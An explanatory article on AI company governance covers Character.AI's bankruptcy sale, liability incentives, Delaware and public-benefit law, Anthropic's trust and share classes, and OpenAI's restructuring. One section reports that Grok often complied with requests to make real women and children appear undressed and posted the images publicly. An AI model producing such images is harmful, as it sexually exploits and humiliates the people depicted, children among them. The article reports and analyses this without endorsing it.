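Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. At an auction in early December, Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney won certain legal claims and a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property for $20 million. The two bids add up to about 5% of the company's 2023 valuation of $1 billion. Smirks and Pangs will not receive the accounts or data of under-18s, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court still has to approve both sales, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

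### Grok and looser limits

xAI marketed Grok as less restricted than other chatbots and built it into X, Elon Musk's social network. In early January 2026, users of X were asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women and in some cases children, so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly.

X responded on 9 January by limiting Grok's image generation on the site to paying subscribers. This made abusers easier to identify, but it also gave people a reason to subscribe. The British prime minister's office objected that X had turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The European Commission and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened investigations, and X announced further limits on editing pictures of real people. Ofcom can fine a company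 up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, so the possible fine would far exceed the revenue from most image-making subscribers.

Grok's audience grew over the same period. In the United States, its share of chatbot app use rose from 12% to over 15%, and the average daily user's time in the app rose from under 14 minutes to nearly 22, according to a March report by Apptopia (2026), which tracks mobile apps. The proportion of users who stopped using the app fell by seven percentage points to about 36%.

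That growth can't all be due to the images. Fortune's *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* gives Grok's share as 1.6% in January 2025, so most of the increase probably came before the scandal. Users also made many of the image requests on X, where they wouldn't count as time in the Grok app. Apptopia's figures don't cover subscriptions, so they can't show how much X earned by charging for image generation. In August 2026, the time each user spent on Grok fell by 13.5%, while it rose by 6.8% across the other chatbots Apptopia followed. The scandal was seven months old by then, so it is unlikely to have caused the drop.

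### Losses now, liability later

A company that makes its chatbot less engaging can measure any loss of users almost immediately, but it may not learn for years, if ever, which lawsuits the change prevented. OpenAI could see within days that people came back more often to HH, a version of ChatGPT it was testing. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI that August. Sewell Setzer's family settled with Character.AI more than a year after suing.

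Delay matters more if the owners might change. Owners who care only about money will make a safety change when:

profit lost now < chance of liability × its size × chance of still owning the company ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years until the liability arrives. Suppose a safety change would cost $10 million in profit and remove a 50% chance of a $40 million liability in three years. At a discount rate of 10%, the expected liability is worth about $15 million today, so the change pays for itself. But if there is only a 50% chance that the current owners will still own the company by then, the expected liability is worth about $7.5 million to them, so they leave the product as it is.

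Character.AI's founders left for Google in 2024 and employees took over ownership, so the people who designed the product were no longer running it when most of the lawsuits were filed, although Google joined the settlements. A buyer of a bankrupt business is usually not liable for most old claims, and people the old company harmed must then share what is left with its other creditors. State attorneys general told the court that any sale had to address the platform's safety and privacy problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

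Selling a company doesn't always spare its owners the cost of lawsuits and fines. Buyers and investors offer less when they expect lawsuits, so owners can lose money before any court rules, as apparently happened at Character.AI. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, weeks after the images spread, and any later fine would fall on SpaceX's shareholders, including those who invested before the purchase. But Musk controlled both companies, so the sale didn't separate him from the consequences.

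Public harm also brings consequences much faster than private harm. Anyone on X could see what Grok was producing, and governments blocked it within about two weeks. Conversations with ChatGPT and Character.AI were private, so outsiders often learned about them only after a family found them on a phone. Meanwhile, Turley's deadline for increasing daily users was the end of December 2025, about ten weeks after he announced the target.

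## What the law and company charters require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Alphabet are all Delaware corporations, so Delaware's statutes and courts, along with each company's charter, determine whether a board may hold back a profitable product and whether anyone can make it stop a dangerous one.

### Directors' duties in an ordinary company

Directors of a Delaware company owe the company and its stockholders a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own. Judges rarely second-guess the decisions themselves. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors acted on adequate information, in good faith and for the company's benefit. A stockholder who objects has to show otherwise, for example by proving that a director stood to gain personally.

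This gives directors wide latitude to favor safety. An ordinary lab's directors could refuse a weapons contract because they expected it to drive away staff or customers. Even if they were wrong, a court would be very unlikely to hold them liable.

Directors have much less discretion once they decide to sell the company for cash. In *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), the Delaware Supreme Court held that when a sale becomes inevitable, the directors' job is to get stockholders the best price. Revlon's board had favoured one bidder partly because it promised to protect the company's noteholders, who were threatening to sue, and the court found this improper. If a careful buyer offers $95 billion for an ordinary lab and a reckless one offers $100 billion, the directors can't choose the lower offer on the grounds that it would make the world safer. They also can't justify it by the lab's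 long-run value, since the stockholders will no longer own any of it.

Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, on Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Gadinis argued that Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Delaware's courts have given boards somewhat more freedom than that. In 2011 a judge let the directors of Airgas, an industrial gas supplier, keep blocking a large cash offer because they sincerely believed the company was worth more. But a board would have a much weaker legal case if it thought a bid was generous and refused it only because it worried about the bidder's effect on society.

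In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a judge ruled that directors of a for-profit company can't defend a policy that openly aims not to maximise its economic value for stockholders. Craigslist's two controlling stockholders, who were also directors, wanted to preserve its culture of public service even after their deaths, so they adopted a "poison pill", a plan that would heavily dilute anyone who built up a large stake. eBay, which owned 28% of Craigslist, sued, and the judge cancelled the plan. He didn't order Craigslist to start charging for its mostly free advertisements. The directors lost because they used company powers against another stockholder while disclaiming any interest in profit. A lab that gives a business reason for its caution faces little risk of the same result.

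Ordinary company law can also require some attention to safety. After a listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell ice cream killed three people, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that a stockholder could sue the directors, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. By analogy, an AI lab's directors would be unwise to ignore what their models could do. But the duty only requires a good-faith effort to monitor the danger, so directors who receive thorough reports about a lawful but risky product can still decide to sell it.

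### What a public benefit corporation changes

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term good of humanity.

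The statute doesn't assign weights to the three interests, so two boards could make opposite decisions about the same product and both say they had balanced them. If a product would earn a lab $1 billion and do $3 billion of expected harm to strangers, one board might reject it because the harm exceeds the profit. Another might approve it because the revenue would pay for safety research and keep the company ahead of less careful rivals.

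Courts would probably accept either decision, because section 365 protects directors for any informed, disinterested decision except one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Unless the charter says otherwise, failing to balance interests properly doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty if the directors had no conflict of interest. This matters because Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty.

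The same section states that directors do not owe a duty to members of the public merely because those people have an interest in the public benefit. If criminals use a model to attack a hospital, the hospital may be able to sue the lab under ordinary liability law, but not on the grounds that the lab's directors gave patients too little weight.

Only stockholders can enforce the balancing duty. In an unlisted company, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price of $88.91 on 20 November 2026, $2 million bought about 22,500 shares, while 2% of the company would have cost more than $30 billion. Going public therefore made it much easier to sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting its mission. A few employees with valuable shareholdings could reach the threshold together,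 as could a group of safety advocates with a wealthy supporter.

Such a group would still have to meet the usual conditions for suing on a company's behalf, which generally include having owned stock when the directors made the decision. It would then have to overcome section 365's protection of directors. A suit might have a chance if the board had never considered the public or had approved a deal that enriched some of its members, but it would have little chance if the directors had read the safety reports and disagreed with them.

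A PBC must also report to stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of people it affects. The report must include objectives and standards for measuring progress, both chosen by the board, as well as facts and an assessment. The statute doesn't require an outside auditor or publication, although a charter can require either, and a listed company's report is unlikely to stay private. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic had wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society.

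Dropping PBC status has become easier. Delaware's 2013 act required the approval of two thirds of the shares. It also let stockholders who objected to a company becoming a PBC have a court value their shares and make the company buy them out. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) subchapter still had a section on the votes required for such changes, which a 2020 amendment removed. The general rule for changing a charter now applies, so the board must propose the change and holders of a majority of the voting stock must approve it, unless the charter requires more.

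If stockholders had to approve the change only by the legal minimum of a majority, Anthropic's founders could approve it alone, because a special share gives them 50.1% of the general vote. A majority of directors would still have to propose the change.

| Question | Ordinary company | PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Can directors refuse profitable business for safety reasons? | Yes, if they can connect the refusal to the company's long-run value | Yes, even if they expect the company to lose by it |
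| In a cash sale, can they choose a safer buyer over a higher bidder? | Generally no | Yes, if the choice is informed, disinterested and reasonable |
| Can they sell a lawful product that puts strangers at risk? | Yes | Yes, after weighing the strangers' interests |
| Can the strangers sue over how directors weighed their interests? | No | No |

Public benefit corporation (PBC) status matters most when a company is being sold. In everyday decisions to turn down profit, it mostly makes directors legally safer and lets them be honest about their reasons. It gives good legal protection to a lab that wants to sacrifice profit, but puts little pressure on a lab that doesn't.

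### Who holds the votes at Anthropic

Anthropic added its own arrangements to the statute. The most important is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and elect part of its board. Anthropic described five classes of stock in its October 2026 prospectus:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, with a combined limit of 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
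| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the trust's directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

Classes F and T have one share each. The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of directors the trust doesn't choose.

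Any four of Anthropic's seven founders can decide how to cast the Class F vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). The seven are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Christopher Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes follow those of the Class A holders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Issuing more stock doesn't dilute the founders' 50.1%. Class F disappears only after the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

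Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, which together make up about a tenth of Anthropic. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but at least 50.1% of the general vote. They would then bear only about two cents of every dollar the company gave up for safety and gain about two cents of every dollar it made by cutting corners. That 2% was worth about $30 billion in November, so money could still influence them.

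The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant at the time of the prospectus. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trustees choose their colleagues and successors by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. They serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit. None of the four made a career in AI safety, and Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

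People often describe the trust as choosing four of Anthropic's seven directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) ("Who really has a say at Anthropic before the IPO") added that it can stop company decisions. Ortutay gives a narrower account, in which the trust elects three directors by itself and the general vote elects three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but cannot appoint or remove that director without the consent of the nominating committee, which Anthropic expects the founders to control.

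Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company", and it used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee. This lets a founder help decide who gets the seventh board seat.

### When the trust and the founders disagree

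Anthropic wrote in *The Long Term Benefit Trust* that it didn't expect the trust to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. It expected the trust to address extreme risks, for example by making sure that the company's leaders had reasons to test models carefully instead of rushing to be first to market.

Suppose the trustees want Anthropic to hold back a new model until it can protect the model from foreign spies, but the founders want to release it. The trustees can't order a delay. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus gives them no authority over strategy or daily management. They can advise the company and choose directors who might order a delay.

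If the trust's three directors favour a delay and the three from the general vote oppose it, the seventh director decides. With that director's support, the board could order the delay and dismiss a chief executive who disobeyed. Without it, the trustees can't force a delay, because replacing their own three directors would gain them no votes and they can't remove the seventh without the committee's consent. The founders apparently can't remove that director alone either, so the result may depend on whom both sides chose for the seat years before the dispute.

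An empty seventh seat would favour the founders. If the other six directors split evenly, a motion to stop the release would fail and management could go ahead. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that the chief executive could break a tie under the charter in force just before the offering. A committee controlled by the founders could also prolong a vacancy by rejecting the trust's nominees. In early October, one of the trust's four seats had been empty since a director resigned in May.

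The trustees can't count on the three directors they elected, either. Directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, not to whoever elected them, and a director the trust chose may think the release is safe.

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, even if it has a majority on the board. The employees would presumably vote through their Class E shares. The original design had a similar feature. In 2023 the trust's designers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that a supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. They called this a "failsafe" against the trustees' actions. The required majority was to grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

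Outsiders have had difficulty establishing the size of that majority. *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* quotes thresholds from an older charter, which may apply to the same mechanism. One route required 85% of the general voting power, excluding the trust's stock. The other required votes from the founders' stock, at least half of one early class of investors' shares and at least 75% of the remaining voting preferred stock. In the charter in force on 7 October 2026, loops found no way to overrule the trust without its consent, and presumed that the power was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published.

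If the founders do need the employees, the employees' views matter a great deal. People who joined Anthropic for its mission might refuse to help the founders overrule trustees who were trying to enforce it. But most employees also own valuable shares, and many might trust the founders' judgement more than that of trustees they had never met.

The founders therefore have the better chance of winning a sudden dispute, unless the seventh director sides with the trust and the staff won't help overrule it. The trust's influence should grow over time, because Class T has no expiry date and Class F ends after enough founders leave. KSL reports that the board will then divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms. An outside investor would then need several elections to replace them all. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point.

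### When the founders and outside shareholders disagree

The founders are in a much stronger position against outside shareholders. Suppose Anthropic refuses a customer worth $10 billion a year because it fears how the customer would use Claude, and every outside shareholder objects. They nominate their own candidates for the three seats filled by the general vote. Even if every Class A share supported those candidates, they would lose by 50.1% to 49.9%. Anthropic warned buyers in the prospectus that Class A holders generally can't affect any stockholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

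According to Zinner, the largest outside investors don't even have that vote, because they hold Class N stock. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the offering and Google owned 13.4%. An unhappy investor could sell, but a buyer of Amazon's shares would get Class A votes and still couldn't outvote the founders.

A lawsuit would probably fail too. The shareholders could easily meet the $2 million threshold, but they would be asking a court to punish a PBC's directors for weighing the public's interests against profit, which the statute requires them to do. The shareholders would have a better case if the directors had turned the customer away to benefit a business they owned.

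The founders would also win if outside shareholders wanted Anthropic to be more careful. A resolution calling for slower development would fail 50.1% to 49.9%, and the same protection for directors' judgement would apply in a lawsuit. Because the Class F share protects whatever the founders decide, it helps safety only to the extent that they choose safety.

If one founder left the holding company and the other six split three to three, the Class F votes would follow the Class A votes, so the public shareholders would in effect choose the three directors. The trust's directors would remain in place.

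Investors who are also suppliers have another kind of influence. Contracts with companies such as Google and AMD determine when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner notes that these contracts give suppliers rights that their shares don't, though this isn't evidence that anyone has used those rights to pressure Anthropic. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and an accompanying private sale, so it could cover those commitments even if a safety decision cut its revenue severely. After that year, it would depend more on customers and lenders, who could influence it without votes because it would need their money.

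### OpenAI and the attorneys general

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, which gives public officials a role that they don't have at Anthropic. American state attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf because charities have no owners to do it. When OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a more conventional company, it had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based.

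OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The business became a PBC called OpenAI Group, and the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received a stake of about 26%, then worth around $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft had about 27%, and employees and other investors had the rest. New investment dilutes these stakes, but the Foundation's control doesn't depend on the size of its stake, because it has special rights to appoint every director of OpenAI Group and remove them at any time.

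Anthropic's trust does not have power over the company's whole board comparable to the OpenAI Foundation's. But the Foundation has a large financial interest in OpenAI's success, while Anthropic's trustees have none in Anthropic's. The Foundation plans to fund medical research with its shares, so it has a legitimate reason to want their price to rise, and that could make it reluctant to delay a product.

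In undertakings to Kathy Jennings, the Delaware attorney general, OpenAI agreed that on questions of safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not stockholders' financial interests. For those questions, this stricter rule replaces the statute's three-way balance. Directors still have to decide what counts as a safety question, and they could argue that the mission itself requires OpenAI to stay ahead of less careful rivals.

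The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can require safeguards and stop the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. The committee could order a delay itself, whereas Anthropic's trustees needed the support of four of seven directors to get one in the earlier dispute over a new model. The committee's first chair under the new structure was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he had the right to attend the company's board meetings as an observer.

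All the other Foundation directors, including Sam Altman, the chief executive, also sat on OpenAI Group's board, so the Foundation was supervising a company run largely by its own directors. OpenAI committed that within a year at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, would not serve on the company's board. That is modest separation, and the other directors could still outvote them.

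OpenAI also agreed to give Jennings advance notice of significant changes to its governance. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, obtained similar commitments on safety and oversight. These agreements allow public officials to enforce OpenAI's promises, which the PBC statute doesn't. Enforcement will depend largely on whether an elected official has the staff and expertise to challenge a company of OpenAI's size, and on whether future attorneys general want to. Private stockholders are less likely to act as enforcers while OpenAI remains unlisted, because at its October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, they would have needed $10 billion of stock to sue over the balancing duty.

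### Alphabet and Meta

Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, have no public-benefit duty. Alphabet's *Certificate of Incorporation* (2022) is the charter of an ordinary Delaware corporation. Google promised not to "be evil" when it went public in 2004, but Ortutay points out that the promise wasn't legally binding.

The founders of Alphabet and Meta keep control through shares with extra votes. Alphabet's Class A shares have one vote each, its Class B shares have ten and its Class C shares have none. At the end of 2024 Larry Page and Sergey Brin held most of the Class B stock and about 52% of the total vote. Neither had a majority alone, so each needed support from the other or from other shareholders. Meta's Class B shares also have ten votes each. In early 2025 they gave Mark Zuckerberg about 61% of the vote, although he owned only about 13% of the company.

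Founders with voting control can protect an unprofitable safety decision from impatient investors about as well as Anthropic's can. If Zuckerberg held back a model for a year, other shareholders couldn't replace Meta's directors without his votes. The directors could defend the delay under the business judgment rule by arguing that an accident would cost Meta more than a year's sales. Their defense would be weaker if they said that the delay would hurt Meta in the long run and they had chosen it for the public's sake.

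Page and Brin together can elect Alphabet's whole board, and Zuckerberg alone can elect Meta's, so these founders also face fewer obstacles to abandoning a safety promise than founders at Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic has directors chosen by the trust, and OpenAI has a committee that can halt a release.

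## Whether governance structures have changed decisions

Defenders of OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust expect these bodies to change what the companies do. Anthropic explained that public benefit corporation status only permits directors to weigh the public's interests against profit, and that it designed the trust to hold directors accountable for doing so. If these structures work, the companies should sometimes reject profitable but harmful actions that an ordinary board would have approved.

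Tallarita (2023), in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, drew lessons from that year's crisis at OpenAI. According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), one lesson was that even a "creative" structure will "struggle" to contain the profit motive. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that "guardians", their term for self-appointed people who can overrule investors, may do too much as well as too little, harming investors and setting back their own cause.

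### How a company drifts

Hart and Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to shed their social commitments. It can start when a takeover bidder offers a high price for a well-behaved company, expecting to make more money by having it behave badly. Many shareholders would dislike the result, but each owns too few shares to feel responsible for it.

Suppose an investor has 1,000 shares worth $100 each, and the bidder offers $110. If the decision were hers alone, she would give up $50,000 to prevent the harm. But she thinks her shares have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, so holding out is worth $5 to her, while selling earns her an extra $10,000. She sells, and so does everyone who reasons the same way. As ProMarket explains, the argument depends on shareholders judging an act by its consequences. An investor who asked what would happen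 if everyone sold might refuse to sell.

Directors who foresee such a bid may raise profits themselves to deter bidders. Many also believe that the law requires them to maximise shareholder value, so a company can gradually shift toward profit even without the threat of a bid.

A hostile bidder can't take over Anthropic, where the founders have 50.1% of the general vote, or OpenAI, where the Foundation appoints the board. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that the labs have guarded against the wrong people. It calls employees and suppliers with large shareholdings "superstakeholders". Like any shareholder, they can complain about a decision they dislike or sell their shares, but researchers can also leave the lab, and a cloud supplier can withhold computing power.

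Employees usually have a reason to be cautious, because they lose their jobs if the company fails. Shares weaken that caution by giving employees a large gain if a risk pays off, and AI researchers can easily find other jobs if it doesn't.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's non-profit board seemed well protected from investors in 2023. It controlled the for-profit business, and its directors owed their duties to the mission. OpenAI had warned investors in writing that the mission came before profit and that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

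On 17 November four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The chair, Greg Brockman, resigned in protest. Microsoft owned 49% of the business and had committed up to $13 billion to it, but learned of the dismissal only minutes beforehand. It said publicly that it remained committed to the partnership but privately pressed for Altman's return, as did Thrive Capital and other investors.

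OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that their duty couldn't be to let the company die. One of them replied that destroying it "could be consistent with the board's mission". On 19 November the board appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would join it to lead a new research team.

The next day, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow them unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The signatories included Mira Murati, whom the board had first chosen to replace Altman, and Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had dismissed him. On 22 November the board gave in. Altman came back, every director except Adam D'Angelo stepped down, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

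Employees had a lot of money at stake. After Altman's dismissal, outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering writing OpenAI's equity down to zero. After he returned, a sale of employees' shares to Thrive closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the previous year. Ignoring dilution, shares worth $1 million at the earlier valuation would have been worth about $2.8 million.

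That doesn't prove employees signed for the money. They may have trusted Altman more than the directors, or feared that the company would collapse. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* acknowledges that its account of the crisis is speculative.

The board was also not trying to stop a profitable product. It reportedly worried that Altman was commercialising AI too quickly and not telling it enough. For example, it learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards. Personal conflicts may have contributed. The crisis is therefore weak evidence about how a board would fare if it blocked a dangerous model and explained why. It is much better evidence that legal control isn't enough. The directors gave in although nobody had outvoted them or won a lawsuit, and holding out might have left them in control of a company with almost no staff.

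Fried and Reiter also think the directors damaged their own cause. Altman kept his job, while most of the directors left and several safety-minded researchers eventually did too. Murati and Sutskever later founded competing companies.

The Harvard Law Review chapter suggests that labs change employees' incentives by paying them partly in shares whose number depends on meeting safety goals. But someone would have to measure safety, and a harm might appear long after a typical three-year award had paid out. A lab could also raise money through bonds that it needn't repay if it achieves its social goals, then use the money to pay employees in cash. Few lenders would accept those terms on anything like the scale a frontier lab needs.

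### The price of new money

OpenAI's structure came under pressure again when the company needed more capital. In December 2024 it announced a plan to turn the business into a PBC with no cap on investors' profits. The non-profit would have a "significant" stake but would lose control. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, made new funding conditional on removing the cap. In spring 2025 it agreed to arrange up to $40 billion, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year.

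OpenAI would also have needed approval from the attorneys general of Delaware and California for the non-profit to give up control. After talks with their offices and with civic leaders, it changed the plan in May 2025.

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' profits | Capped, at up to 100 times their investment | No cap | No cap |
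| Who controls the business | The non-profit | Shareholders, including the non-profit | The non-profit |
| How directors treat safety and profit | Mission before profit | Balance them | Consider only the mission on safety questions |

OpenAI removed the cap on investors' profits, but the non-profit kept control. The sceptics were therefore right about the cap, and they would probably have been right about control too if OpenAI had been free to decide. The company had proposed to end the non-profit's control, which was meant to protect its mission, and changed course only after public officials became involved.

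OpenAI had been changing its mission statement for years. In 2015 it described its research as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019, when it took Microsoft's first $1 billion, it dropped those words and promised to build AI that "is safe and benefits all of humanity". The 2025 version keeps the promise to benefit humanity but leaves out the word "safe".

In an interview for *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried thought the last change mattered little because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety. He was more worried about OpenAI's planned stock-market listing. If OpenAI's structure prevented it from getting a reasonable valuation, he wouldn't be surprised if it asked the attorneys general to modify their agreement.

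### Objections from outside and inside

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders and early funders, sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024 to enforce the company's original mission, accusing them of betraying it by working with Microsoft to make money from the technology. He dropped the case in June and filed a similar one in August. On 18 May 2026 a federal jury ruled against him, Gioino reports, after former directors had testified that Altman misled them.

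The verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI drifted from its mission. A jury decides whether a plaintiff has proved a legal claim, and OpenAI could have abandoned its ideals without breaking a promise that Musk could enforce. Musk was also poorly placed to defend the mission, since he owned a competitor that would have gained from OpenAI's difficulties.

That competitor, xAI, had been a public benefit corporation. Gadinis (2026) notes in teaching slides that it held the status in Nevada for about a year, from 2023 to 2024, before becoming a standard corporation. In 2024, the year xAI gave up the status, Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The change is a clear example of drift in legal form, but public benefit status had required little of xAI's directors, and losing it isn't evidence that the company made any particular decision differently afterwards.

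OpenAI's new structure faced a less direct test on 9 October 2026, when the company announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests ahead of safety. The Associated Press gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

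Korbak reported being told that the problem was how communication with METR, the outside evaluator, was handled, and replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI maintained that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three may have mishandled confidential information, as OpenAI said, even if that information concerned safety, as they said. Outsiders can't judge whether dismissal was reasonable without knowing what the three shared and what OpenAI had authorised them to share.

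The effect on other employees may matter more for governance. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The Foundation's safety committee can stop a release, but its members depend heavily on staff to tell them when something is wrong. If employees become afraid to speak up, the committee will still have this power but will use it less well.

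### Structure or founders at Anthropic

No public record shows Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust opposing management. Gadinis wrote in July 2026 that it had "never been stress-tested", and Fried made the same point to Gioino in June. The trust's designers described it in 2023 as "a kind of modest experiment" on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

A lack of public conflict could mean that the trust is working, since management might consult the trustees early and drop plans they dislike. It could also mean that the trustees agree with management on everything important, or that they avoid fights they expect to lose. Fried expects them to avoid such fights at least sometimes. Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could end the trust's powers, and he thought the trustees would "back off" from anything investors strongly opposed.

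The trust also had less control over the board than its four of the seven seats suggested. For some matters, the charter in force before the listing allowed investors to require the support of 61% of the directors, more than the trust's 57%, or of one particular director. One of the four directors chosen by the trust was also a founder, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei.

Only one of the original five trustees, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remained when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Those who had left included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI follow human intentions. None of the remaining trustees made a career in AI safety, so the trust may be less able to challenge management on technical questions, although Ben Bernanke, one of the newer trustees, could well be better at resisting financial pressure.

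Anthropic held back the first version of Claude in 2022 and did not create the trust until June 2023, so the founders deserve more credit for that decision than the trust does. The company was already a public benefit corporation in 2022, but an ordinary company's directors could have made the same choice by arguing that a rushed release would hurt the business.

Anthropic's February 2026 refusal of the Pentagon's terms is harder to attribute to its governance structure. Andrew Muchin Goldblatt, in a paper whose abstract appears on LexBlog, compares Anthropic with OpenAI, which had the more elaborate mission structure but did not visibly resist the government. Goldblatt concludes that "leadership conviction, not corporate form" made the difference.

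That is a reasonable reading, but two companies are too few to isolate the effect of structure, and OpenAI said it had obtained similar protections. Anthropic's structure may also have helped Dario Amodei without anyone noticing. In February the founders each owned a little under 2% of the company and did not yet have their 50.1% vote. Directors chosen entirely by investors might have told Amodei to sign, or replaced him. But investors put another $65 billion into Anthropic three months later, so there is little sign they wanted him gone.

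A disagreement between the trust and the founders would be much better evidence. If the founders wanted to release a model and the trustees got it delayed, the structure would have changed the decision. When the founders themselves refuse something, the trust at most protects a decision they have already made.

### What Anthropic's share price can show

On the first page of its prospectus, Anthropic told prospective shareholders about its directors' balancing duty and called its governance structure "novel". Anthropic also warned in the filing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Nolan reported.

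Anthropic was less definite about what it would give up. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company will accept evaluators inside it but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. He also notes the prospectus's claim that Anthropic will lose to rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI. An investor could reasonably conclude that Anthropic might refuse particular customers but planned to keep competing.

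Anthropic pledged at least 5% of its stock to a fund for public benefit, according to Ortutay. At the offering price, that stock was worth roughly $75 billion. Investors can account for a sacrifice of known size much more easily than for a safety decision that the company might make years later.

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 19 November 2026, raising about $81 billion. The shares closed 17% higher that day, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). They fell below the offering price within a week, according to *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats, 2026). By 4 December they were at around $120, about 45% above the offering price, Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

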